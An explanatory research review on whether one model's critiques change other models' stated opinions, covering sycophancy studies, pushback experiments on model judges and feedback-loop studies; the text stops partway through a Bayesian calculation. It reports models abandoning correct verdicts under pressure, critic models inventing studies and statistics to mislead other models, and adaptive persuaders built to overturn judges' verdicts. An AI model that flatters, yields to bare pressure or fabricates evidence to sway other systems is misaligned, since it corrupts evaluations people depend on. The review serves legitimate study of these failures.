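# Do an AI critic's comments change other models' opinions?

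## What it means for a critique to change a model's opinion

Suppose an essay argues that cities should stop requiring new buildings to provide parking. A large language model posts a comment objecting that without this rule, residents' cars will fill the neighbouring streets. Five other models rate the essay's claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once with only the essay and once with the objection added. Their ratings are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 without the objection and, in the same order, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2 with it. Two models lower their ratings, one from agreement to neutral and the other from agreement to disagreement. The ratings alone do not establish that the objection persuaded the model that changed sides.

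The *critic* is the model that writes the objection. A *judge* is a model asked to give a verdict or score on a claim, a text or an answer. A *panel* is a group of judges that answer the same question, and a reader can combine or compare their answers. A judge's *stated opinion* is the verdict, score or stance it gives. Calling it a stated opinion doesn't imply anything about what the model believes inwardly. Developers widely use judges to score other models' answers and to sort harmful content from harmless, so much of the evidence comes from grading tasks and little from essays.

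*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user or another speaker at the expense of accuracy, though usage varies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, apply the word to a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, which builds a motive into the definition. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give reasons to leave the motive out. They asked four leading models multiple-choice questions, included a user's claim supporting a wrong answer, and told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The false claim shifted the answers about equally in both cases. Models also followed the same claim when it came from someone other than the user. On this account, revising an answer in light of new information is generally useful, but sycophantic models give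 a bare assertion more weight than its support deserves.

Shapira and colleagues also judge a revision by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer proves correct, since good evidence can point the wrong way and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. This is the only usable standard for the parking claim, which has no answer key. The judge that went from 4 to 2 may have deferred to the critic or met a consideration that deserved two points, and the change in score would be the same in both cases. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy, so two figures under that name may not be comparable.

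### Stated opinions and settled beliefs

A model's rating of 4 depends on the wording of the question, the permitted answers, any earlier text and usually some randomness in the choice of words. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x*, drawn from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*). A shift is the difference between *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), the distribution with no earlier text, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the distribution after the model has taken in some context *c*. A critique is one possible *c*. Geng and colleagues add that neither a model's statements nor its actions need match an internal belief, and that the two can shift by different amounts. After debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs and 40.0% of its choices in tasks where each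 choice implied a stance. GPT-5 changed more of its stated beliefs (54.7%) than its choices (40.6%).

The format or wording of a question can change a model's answer without any new argument. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave substantively different answers to a popular multiple-choice test of political views when they did not have to pick one of the options. Paraphrasing the test's statements also changed answers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, compared pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Some of an objection's effect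 may therefore come from its vocabulary rather than its argument.

A model's outputs may still reflect something stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They then tried to predict a model's answers from a single inferred number, interpreted as its degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best of them, the probability the model gave when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all its other answers. Weaker models were much less coherent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that in diagnostic tasks, models' decisions reflected information about the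 patient that their reported probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

So a strong model's stated opinion is a fair guide to its answers on related questions. But all the questions in these two studies had a true answer, unlike the parking question. Part of the inferred belief was also specific to a single conversation. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about the same case several times before asking for a probability, roughly half of the variation in the replies was associated with the particular chain of reasoning that preceded them. So two copies of one model can read the same essay and rate it differently.

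### How the critique arrives

In the parking example, the critic posted an objection and the judges then received it. A posted critique can reach a model in several ways. A developer may include it in the training data of a later model, where it can alter the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A model that can search the web may find the critique while working on an answer. Or a user, an experimenter or another program may place it in the prompt, the input to which the model responds.

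An effect that comes through training would carry over to every later conversation, but it is hard to isolate because a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways. A critique that a model finds through search or is given directly changes only the context, so a new conversation ordinarily starts without it. Most experiments put the critique in the prompt, so their results describe models that have certainly received it. The effect of posting a critique in public also depends on how often models come across it, and there is separate evidence on that. If an objection reverses 20% of verdicts among models that read it, and a search finds it in one conversation out of ten, it reverses about 2% of verdicts overall.

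A prompt can present a critique in two ways. A fresh model can receive the claim and the objection together and give one verdict, or a model can give its verdict first and receive the objection in the next message. Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared the two in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using the same multiple-choice questions, on which two models disagreed. They presented the rival answer to a model either as a user's rebuttal or side by side with the model's own earlier answer, with a request to select the more accurate one. Models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a rebuttal, which is relevant to the view that setting matters more than content.

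When a fresh model gives each verdict, no opinion changes, strictly speaking. The researcher compares verdicts given with and without the objection, and the difference shows how the objection affects a first reading. In the follow-up arrangement, one model revises its own verdict, but the revision reflects both the content of the objection and the pressure of a speaker who disagrees. The second ratings of the parking claim could have come from either procedure, and their meaning depends on which one was used.

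### Measuring a change

The simplest measure is the *reversal rate*, the share of verdicts that flip under a given condition. In the parking case it is one in five. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers must decide which changes to count. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, counted every final answer that differed from the first. Kim and Khashabi counted only cases where the model adopted the challenger's answer. This test is stricter because it excludes cases where the model switches from A to C after the challenger argued for B. Where an answer key exists, a change toward the correct answer is *corrective* and a change away from it is *corrupting*.

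A second measure is movement on a scale, such as the fall in the parking claim's mean rating from 3.4 to 2.8. Opposite movements cancel out in a mean. Geng and colleagues avoid this on their scale of 0 to 100 by counting any movement away from a model's starting side as positive. But near the midpoint, their measure can show a shift even without a critique, because a score that lands by chance at 45 will often come out higher the next time, and one that lands at 55 will often come out lower.

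A critique can also lower a model's confidence without changing its verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each verdict, and the mean dropped from 89 to 82 after a challenge. But every rating was between 70 and 100, even for verdicts the judges later reversed, so the ratings were little help in predicting which verdicts would change. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how firmly a model held an answer from how far a claim moved it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones.

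A scale can't show changes in opinion that are smaller than its steps. A yes-or-no verdict is the same at 95% confidence as at 55%. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models judge the same items, both with a binary verdict and on a scale of 1 to 5. On the five-point scale it counted only moves of two or more points, so it would have missed the judge that lowered its rating of the parking claim from 4 to 3. After a single expression of mild doubt, the judges changed 14.0% of binary verdicts and 0.5% of five-point ratings. By the tenth repetition the figures were 26.7% and 12.3%, because the five-point ratings tended to shift gradually. An experimenter who used only the five-point scale and stopped after one message would have found almost no change.

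Binary choices can also hide differences. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B changed 24.4% of its stated beliefs both after a two-sided debate and after one-sided persuasion with information. On a scale of 0 to 100, however, it moved an average of 13.4 points after the debate and 8.6 after the persuasion.

### What would have happened without the critique

Some verdicts change by chance. If a judge answers "agree" with probability 0.8 each time, independently, then two askings will produce different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A researcher who asked once before the critique and once after it would record a reversal rate of 32% even if the critique had no effect. Researchers can measure this chance variation by repeating the identical question without the critique and counting how often the verdict changes. *Jagged Judges* did this,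 and also added random strings of characters to the instructions and swapped the order in which two arguments appeared. Averaged over these tests, the nine models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. Only change above that baseline needs further explanation.

A model asked to think again may infer from the request alone that something was wrong with its first answer. *Neutral reconsideration* controls for this by asking the model to reconsider without giving an objection. Dutta and Moharir ran both controls on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older models, which chose the better of two answers in 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutral reconsideration changed none. Challenges in favour of the answer the judge had rejected reversed 49% of verdicts.

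The controls make the 49% hard to attribute to chance. But they do not show that the judges followed the argument, because each challenge opposed the first verdict, so any reversal would look like agreement with the challenger. Dutta and Moharir ran a second version in which they chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the first verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts and ended on the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. The challenges had led judges to change verdicts, but not towards the favoured answer overall. A matching test for the parking claim would give the judges a comment that defends the essay, similar in length and tone to the objection. If ratings fell after that comment too, the objection's point about crowded streets would be an unlikely cause of the original drop.

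### Early findings

The earliest research on these changes studied how models respond to users rather than to AI critics. Laban and colleagues credit Ethan Perez and colleagues with first pointing out, in 2022, that models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often dropped correct answers, even ones in which they had stated high confidence, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Laban and colleagues tried five such challenges on ten models and seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The share of answers changed ranged from 27% for "Are you sure?" to 57% for "I don't think so, are you sure?" None of these challenges gave a reason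 to doubt the answer, so the findings concern pressure more than criticism. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, and later sections give newer results.

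## The view that models give way to criticism too easily

Researchers who think models yield too easily point out that a model judge nearly always gives the same verdict when asked the same question twice, but often reverses it when someone objects. Dutta and Moharir call consistency across repeated questions "stability" and reserve "robustness" for resistance to a challenge. They argue that developers who check only for stability will trust verdicts that a single message can overturn. On this view, a critic can change other models' stated opinions without being right, so such a change is weak evidence about the disputed claim.

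Plenty of evidence shows that objections lead models to reverse their verdicts. It is harder to show that these reversals depend little on the merit of the objection, because most experiments only test objections to the judge's first verdict.

### Nine judges under increasing pressure

The broadest evidence comes from *Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged items from six datasets on seven tasks, each in a yes/no and a five-point version. The tasks included judging whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a passage was toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether a reply to a political question hedged or refused to answer.

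After giving a first verdict, each judge received up to ten messages disputing it. The mildest script only expressed doubt. A second gave an argument for the opposite verdict, and a third attributed such an argument to an experienced expert. The fourth presented three arguments, supposedly from three independent reviewers who all disagreed with the judge. Another condition rotated through these four scripts. In the last condition, another model, the adaptive persuader, read the whole conversation and wrote each new message to counter the judge's latest reasoning.

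Models also wrote the arguments in the scripts, so apart from the expressions of doubt, the criticism came from AI. However, the messages looked like an ordinary user's replies, and the critics had instructions to argue for the opposite verdict whatever its merits. The experiment therefore tests resistance to one-sided advocacy, a harsher condition than an honest review. The average shares of changed verdicts were as follows.

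| Challenge | Yes/no, first message | Yes/no, tenth message | Five-point, first message | Five-point, tenth message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Rotation of the four scripts | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
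| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

In the tests without a challenge, the same nine judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest, at 2%, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

The summary of *Jagged Judges* gives higher figures than the table, with 25–71% of verdicts changed under scripted pushback and 62–91% against the adaptive persuader. Both are ranges across tasks. The first matches the results for a single script, the claimed consensus, on yes/no tasks after ten messages, from 25% for toxicity to 71% for spotting AI-written text. The second counts an item as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, so each item had three chances to change. The table is a better guide to how often one critic changes one verdict.

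The claimed consensus had the largest initial effect of any challenge, but its effect levelled off after about four messages and the adaptive persuader eventually overtook it. Repeating this claim also moved more verdicts than rotating through all four scripts. It may have been more effective partly because the message contained three arguments, while the other scripts contained at most one. Attributing a single argument to an expert added less than three points on either scale.

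The answer scale affected the direction of the changes as well as their timing. On the same items, yes/no verdicts moved more often toward the stricter answer, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while five-point ratings moved more often toward the lenient one. In the task on hedging, 87.5% of the yes/no changes were toward finding that the reply hedged, compared with 27.8% of the five-point changes. If the judges had been responding mainly to the arguments, the scale should not have made so much difference.

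Five of the six datasets have an answer key. On these, 56–63% of the changes under the scripts were corrupting, as were 70% of those against the adaptive persuader. Corrective changes were a statistically significant majority in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. But the critics disputed every first verdict, right or wrong, so a judge that was usually right had more chances to abandon a correct verdict than to fix an error. A critic that objected only after finding an error would be more likely to prompt a corrective change.

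The critic's identity also mattered, even though the judges did not know it. Claude 4.6 Opus reversed 70% of verdicts when the judge was another copy of itself, but 47% when the judge was a model from another company. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, reversing 19% of its own copies' verdicts and 36% of those given by other companies' models. Testing a model's criticism on its own copies can therefore give a poor estimate of its effect on other models.

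### Reversal without persuasion

Dutta and Moharir's experiment, published in June 2026, is much smaller than Meta's but includes a control that Meta's lacks. The two GPT-4o judges chose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used collections of instructions for chatbots. They then received one of three challenges: an expression of doubt, a report that experts disagreed, or reasons for preferring one of the answers.

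The 49% reversal rate came from the version in which every challenge opposed the first verdict. Claims of expert disagreement had the largest effect, reversing 74% of verdicts and cutting the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%. Where a human preference was on record, 64% of reversals moved away from it. The judges reversed their wrong verdicts somewhat more often than their right ones (54% versus 45%). The challenges also changed the rank of six of the eight systems being compared.

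When Dutta and Moharir chose the favoured answer regardless of the first verdict, much of this damage disappeared. Agreement with human preferences fell by about three points under claims of expert disagreement and did not fall under the other two challenges. The overall ranking of the six named systems stayed the same. The judges still reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but these reversals produced no overall shift toward the favoured answer.

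A rough calculation shows why this looks more like instability than persuasion. Of every 100 verdicts, about 51 already matched the answer the challenger would go on to favour, and 49 did not. If the judges had followed the challenger, all 19 or so reversals would have come from the 49, and about 70 verdicts would have ended on the favoured side. About 49 did, so roughly 9 verdicts must have moved toward the favoured answer and 11 away from it. The judges reversed a verdict about as often after a message that supported it as after one that opposed it.

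The judges seem to have taken these messages as a sign that something was wrong, and they sometimes responded by switching to the other answer, whichever it was. A persuasive argument should instead move verdicts toward its conclusion. The wording may have contributed, because a judge could easily have taken a report that experts disagree as a correction, even when it was meant to support the judge's own choice.

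By the same calculation, only about 9 of the 49 opposed verdicts (18%) in the second version moved to the challenger's side. Changing how the favoured answer is chosen should not by itself lower the rate among opposed verdicts from 49% to 18%, so the two versions probably differed in some other way. The 49% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical objection.

Two further results are consistent with instability. In a sequence of three challenges, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after a claim of expert disagreement and 18.6% after a message giving reasons, by which point many judges had gone back to their first answer. The explanations for reversed verdicts also shared little wording with the original ones, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir read this as rationalisation after the fact,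 but low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also explain its verdict differently.

Meta's table supports the same view. After ten messages, repeated doubt with no argument had changed 26.7% of yes/no verdicts, and a repeated counterargument had changed 24.0%. At the first message, though, the argument added about five points on either scale. The adaptive persuader also kept changing more verdicts after the fixed scripts had levelled off, so new arguments aimed at the judge's reasoning may have an effect of their own. But the persuader always argued against the judge's first verdict, so the results cannot distinguish judges that followed the argument from judges that gave way under pressure.

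Two models from the GPT-4o family are also too few to settle the question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models including GPT-4o gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice, which should move their answers toward the adviser's.

### Misleading feedback between models

In many automated systems, one model drafts an answer, another comments on it, and the first revises. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Salesforce, tested what happens when the comments are bad. The "judge" in the title writes objections, so it is a critic in this report's terms. The researchers told the answering model to assess the feedback critically and to revise only when a change was warranted, which should have made it harder to mislead.

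Some critics objected to every answer, and others only to correct ones. Some gave no reasons, some invented studies and statistics, and some quoted real web pages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o answered 96.5% correctly at first. After one round with a critic that objected to every answer without giving reasons, its accuracy fell to 76.0%. When the critic invented evidence instead, accuracy fell to 54.6%.

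The gap between those two results complicates the instability account. The critic objected to every answer in both cases, but invented evidence did more harm than disapproval alone, so GPT-4o was responding to the content of the feedback, even though it was false. A critic that is wrong but writes convincingly may do more damage than one that merely complains. The critic's ability also mattered. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when a copy of itself supplied the invented evidence, and to 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 did.

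Models trained to reason step by step were much more resistant. Given the same invented evidence, o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.6% to 95.4%. Its accuracy fell further on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 68.7% to 54.3%, when conversational critics attacked only correct answers. Over four rounds of criticism, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often alternated between right and wrong answers, while o4-mini mostly kept its answers. The alternation resembles the way verdicts changed and then returned in Dutta and Moharir's sequence of challenges.

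Criticism with real web sources reduced accuracy the most, and most of the stronger models lost more than half of their accuracy. This is the least convincing evidence that models yield too easily. To build the test, Ming and colleagues kept only questions for which a search agent had found plausible support for a different answer in three separate attempts. A model that changes its answer after reading a relevant source may be weighing evidence reasonably, even if the answer key marks it wrong. The models did handle the ambiguity badly, however, because they gave several answers or pointed out that the question was ambiguous in at most 27% of cases when the instructions allowed them to do so.

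### Objections to the evidence

Meta's researchers chose difficult items in most of their datasets, which makes judges look less steady than they would be in ordinary use. They repeated the yes/no version of one safety task on 100 items drawn at random. The scripted challenges changed 12.4–19.6% of verdicts, 5.3–12.7 percentage points lower than on the selected items. The adaptive persuaders did about as well on both sets, with at least one of the three succeeding on 70.3% of the random items and 69.7% of the selected ones. On this task, the choice of items therefore inflated the scripted figures but accounted for only part of them.

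Some changes on borderline items may be appropriate, since there is less reason to keep a verdict when the case for it is weak. On safety items where the human annotators had split, the claimed consensus changed 37.0% of yes/no verdicts, compared with 26.6% where they had been unanimous. Initial disagreement among the nine judges also predicted which verdicts would change. Still, ambiguity does not easily explain why more than a quarter of verdicts changed on items where all the human annotators agreed.

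Models can also give up facts that are not in doubt. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged 16 models on five basic propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They offered no evidence against the propositions, and instead appealed to the relationship with the user and to general scepticism about what a model can know. Every model abandoned or suspended judgment on a proposition in at least one line of conversation. Some models from February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025 and rejected appeals that had worked on the older group. However, the criterion favoured the challenger, because each dialogue had 20 turns and Sokol and colleagues counted a failure at a given turn if it occurred in any of five runs. Their results show that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

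None of these experiments tested people in the same way, so they cannot show that models yield more than humans do. Scientific peer review allows a loose comparison. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, then answered the models' criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that human reviewers at the same conference left 81% of their scores unchanged after authors' rebuttals in 2024 and 75% in 2025.

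The human reviewers changed their scores less often, even though real authors could offer them evidence. But the comparison overstates their steadiness for two reasons. ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer could not raise a score by half a point, the average rise among the AI reviewers. Human reviewers also joined the discussion for only 40% of reviews in 2024 and 51% in 2025, so some scores probably stayed the same because of inattention. *ReviewerToo* (2025) offers some evidence on whether yielding makes an AI reviewer worse. Its AI reviewers performed less well after rounds of rebuttal, possibly because they deferred to the authors.

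Much of the evidence also comes from models that answered without reasoning first. In Meta's experiment, the OpenAI and Anthropic judges ran with reasoning switched off. The three judges that ran with it on, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, kept the most verdicts. Differences between companies could explain part of that, but the two versions of Grok-4.1 also differed. Averaged over all the kinds of challenge, the version with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and the version without kept 65%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that whether pushback leads a model to abandon correct answers or to repair wrong ones depends on how much it may write before it answers. Developers who switch reasoning off to save money on large grading jobs may therefore get judges that give way more easily.

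It is less clear whether newer models still have the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated the first replies of 102 models from 17 companies to users who had stated a leaning on a decision. All the models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it, with no trend toward more sycophancy over time. But a model could keep siding with users in first replies while becoming less likely to drop a verdict after an objection. Studies of pushback are also hard to compare with each other. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that some record a single letter as the answer while others have a grader interpret free text.

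The most important objection in practice is that many judges are never challenged. A developer typically sends a judge an item, records its verdict and ends the conversation. *Jagged Judges* accepts that its results from tests without a challenge are the most relevant to such one-shot systems. It also expects challenges to become more common as judges take on other roles, for instance when a user, or a model acting for the user, appeals against an automated moderation decision. Models already receive criticism routinely in systems where they revise one another's work.

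Nearly all the reversal rates above come from models that had already answered and then faced disagreement. These rates probably overstate how much the same objection would sway a model that has not yet answered and reads the objection alongside the claim, as a judge may do with a published comment.

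## The view that models hold their opinions even against sound criticism

Other researchers find that when a critic correctly explains a mistake in a model's answer, the model often repeats the answer, or incorporates part of the correction and still gets the question wrong. On this view, if a panel keeps its verdicts after a critique, that does not show the critique was weak, because the panel might have kept them after a sound objection too.

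In the main experiment behind this view, the critic has the right answer and objects only when the model's answer is wrong. This avoids a weakness of the pushback studies, in which the critic disputed every first verdict.

### A critic that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model, the solver, answer a question. If the answer was wrong, a critic (GPT-4.1 mini) received the question, the solver's attempts so far, the correct answer and, where the dataset had one, a worked solution. The critic explained which step had gone wrong and how to fix it. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did. The solver then received all its earlier attempts, with the comments on them, and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The loop stopped once an answer was right, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

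The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16.

Jiang and colleagues compared each solver with a ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback. The solvers improved mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off. After ten rounds, even the best were 15–25 points below the ceiling on AIME and 3–8 points below it on GPQA. No solver got more than 20% of the base-16 problems right, although the ceiling was lower there because the critic also made mistakes.

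The explanations did help. With them, Llama-4-Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when the critic said only that the answer was wrong. Extra attempts can raise accuracy by themselves, and *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) warns that without a control for repeated attempts, researchers can mistake additional computation for use of the feedback. The model got just as many attempts without the explanations, so the difference must come largely from what they contained.

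The bare message also produced the clearest sign of models holding on to an answer. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. Maverick had ten attempts and still finished at about 86%. Jiang and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options even after being told they were wrong.

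### Refusal or inability

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. o4-mini attributed 63–100% of them to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications.

However, "resistance" in this scheme covers any failure to use valid feedback, which would include a solver that accepts that its algebra was wrong, starts again and makes a new mistake. On a hard mathematics problem, that is closer to inability than to holding an opinion. The AIME gap of 15–25 points is also only about five to seven problems, since the 2024 competition had 30. A judge rating a contested claim only has to choose another score, not work out a new answer, so the multiple-choice results are the better guide to what a judge would do.

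Some of the resistance may have been justified. In one example, Llama-4-Scout answered that the Green Revolution began with wheat. The critic, following the answer key, hinted at a different crop without naming it, and Llama-4-Scout repeated its answer. That answer is defensible because many accounts of the Green Revolution begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico.

Jiang and colleagues then stopped the solvers from repeating rejected answers. They drew 25 answers at a time from each of the two Llama 4 models, discarded any that the critic had already rejected and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose but stayed below the ceiling, so repetition accounts for only part of the gap. In the remaining cases, the solvers could not find the right answer even when they had to give a new one.

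Four possible explanations found little support:

- **Confidence.** The probability a solver gave to its first answer did not predict how much it would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Llama-3.3 was no more resistant on questions about people and things with heavily visited Wikipedia pages.
- **Complexity.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on the easier five-digit version.
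- **Hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. On GPQA, only 2 of the 29 questions that at least one of them missed defeated all three.

These results make simple versions of each explanation unlikely, but each test used only one to three solvers and a few tasks. All five solvers date from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

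*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compared models' revisions of flawed responses with and without external feedback. On naturalistic examples, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model improved more but still left nearly half of the problems unresolved.

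Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the friction. Other researchers have tested several possible causes, but few used sound criticism as directly as *Feedback Friction* did.

### Prior knowledge

A model's training may outweigh the text in its prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges that classified users' requests as safe or unsafe. They changed the definition of "unsafe" in the judges' instructions. One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including neutral requests for information. On a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Leaving out the original definition made almost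 no difference to the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they had relied on their training rather than on the definition.

When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but removed every reference to safety and called the two categories 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. The idea of safety that the judges learned in training seems to have interfered with new rules they could otherwise follow.

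New facts had more effect than new definitions. Alloula and colleagues wrote requests containing slang and events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know, and supplied short explanations. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06. Judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on these requests as on the multilingual set, where they already knew most of the terms. By the same logic, a comment on the parking essay that reports a new survey of street parking should change more ratings than one that disputes how much drivers' convenience should count.

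*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found much larger effects. Its judges read a written policy and records of an AI agent's actions. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one reversed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. Judges that ignored their instructions would be unlikely to do this. But the judges reacted about as strongly to rewrites that changed a policy's structure but not its meaning. A judge may therefore respond to the text without distinguishing changes in meaning from changes in structure.

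*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between a judge model's knowledge and the reference answer it is given. The 13 judges had to mark a candidate answer as correct or incorrect according to the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced the true reference with a false one, such as the name of a different person. The task was still easy, because the judge only had to compare the candidate with the reference. Yet on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges' most common error was to reject candidates that matched the false reference.

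Lee and colleagues also chose questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the true reference. When they used the judge's answer as the replacement reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could compare answers with a reference and failed mainly when it contradicted what they had learned. The losses were also greater when the false reference named a famous person. *Feedback Friction* found no such effect of familiarity, but its solvers had to find a new answer, while these judges only had to accept one they were shown.

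In both experiments the new text was an instruction or a deliberate falsehood, so neither shows that models reject sound criticism. Outside this unusual task, a judge is right to distrust a false statement. The effect may also be weaker in models that reason before answering. GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test with random or plausible replacements. On SciQ, the open-weight model Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points with random replacements, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. Neither larger size alone nor more detailed instructions helped.

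Models don't always rely on their prior knowledge, either. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers when a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool supposedly supported a wrong one. Those models had to answer the question themselves, whereas Lee and colleagues' judges had to grade someone else's answer by a standard that contradicted their prior knowledge.

### Attachment to a visible answer

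A model may also stick to an answer because it can see that the answer was its own. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. The experimenters had invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. In half of the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the experimenters replaced that answer with "xx".

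The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident in it, even when the adviser's answer was hidden and the model had no new information. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency.

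Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was merely copying the answer it could see. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not copying blindly. Its tendency to keep a visible answer also depended on treating the answer as its own. When told that the answer came from a different language model, it changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

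Bayes' rule makes it possible to measure Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

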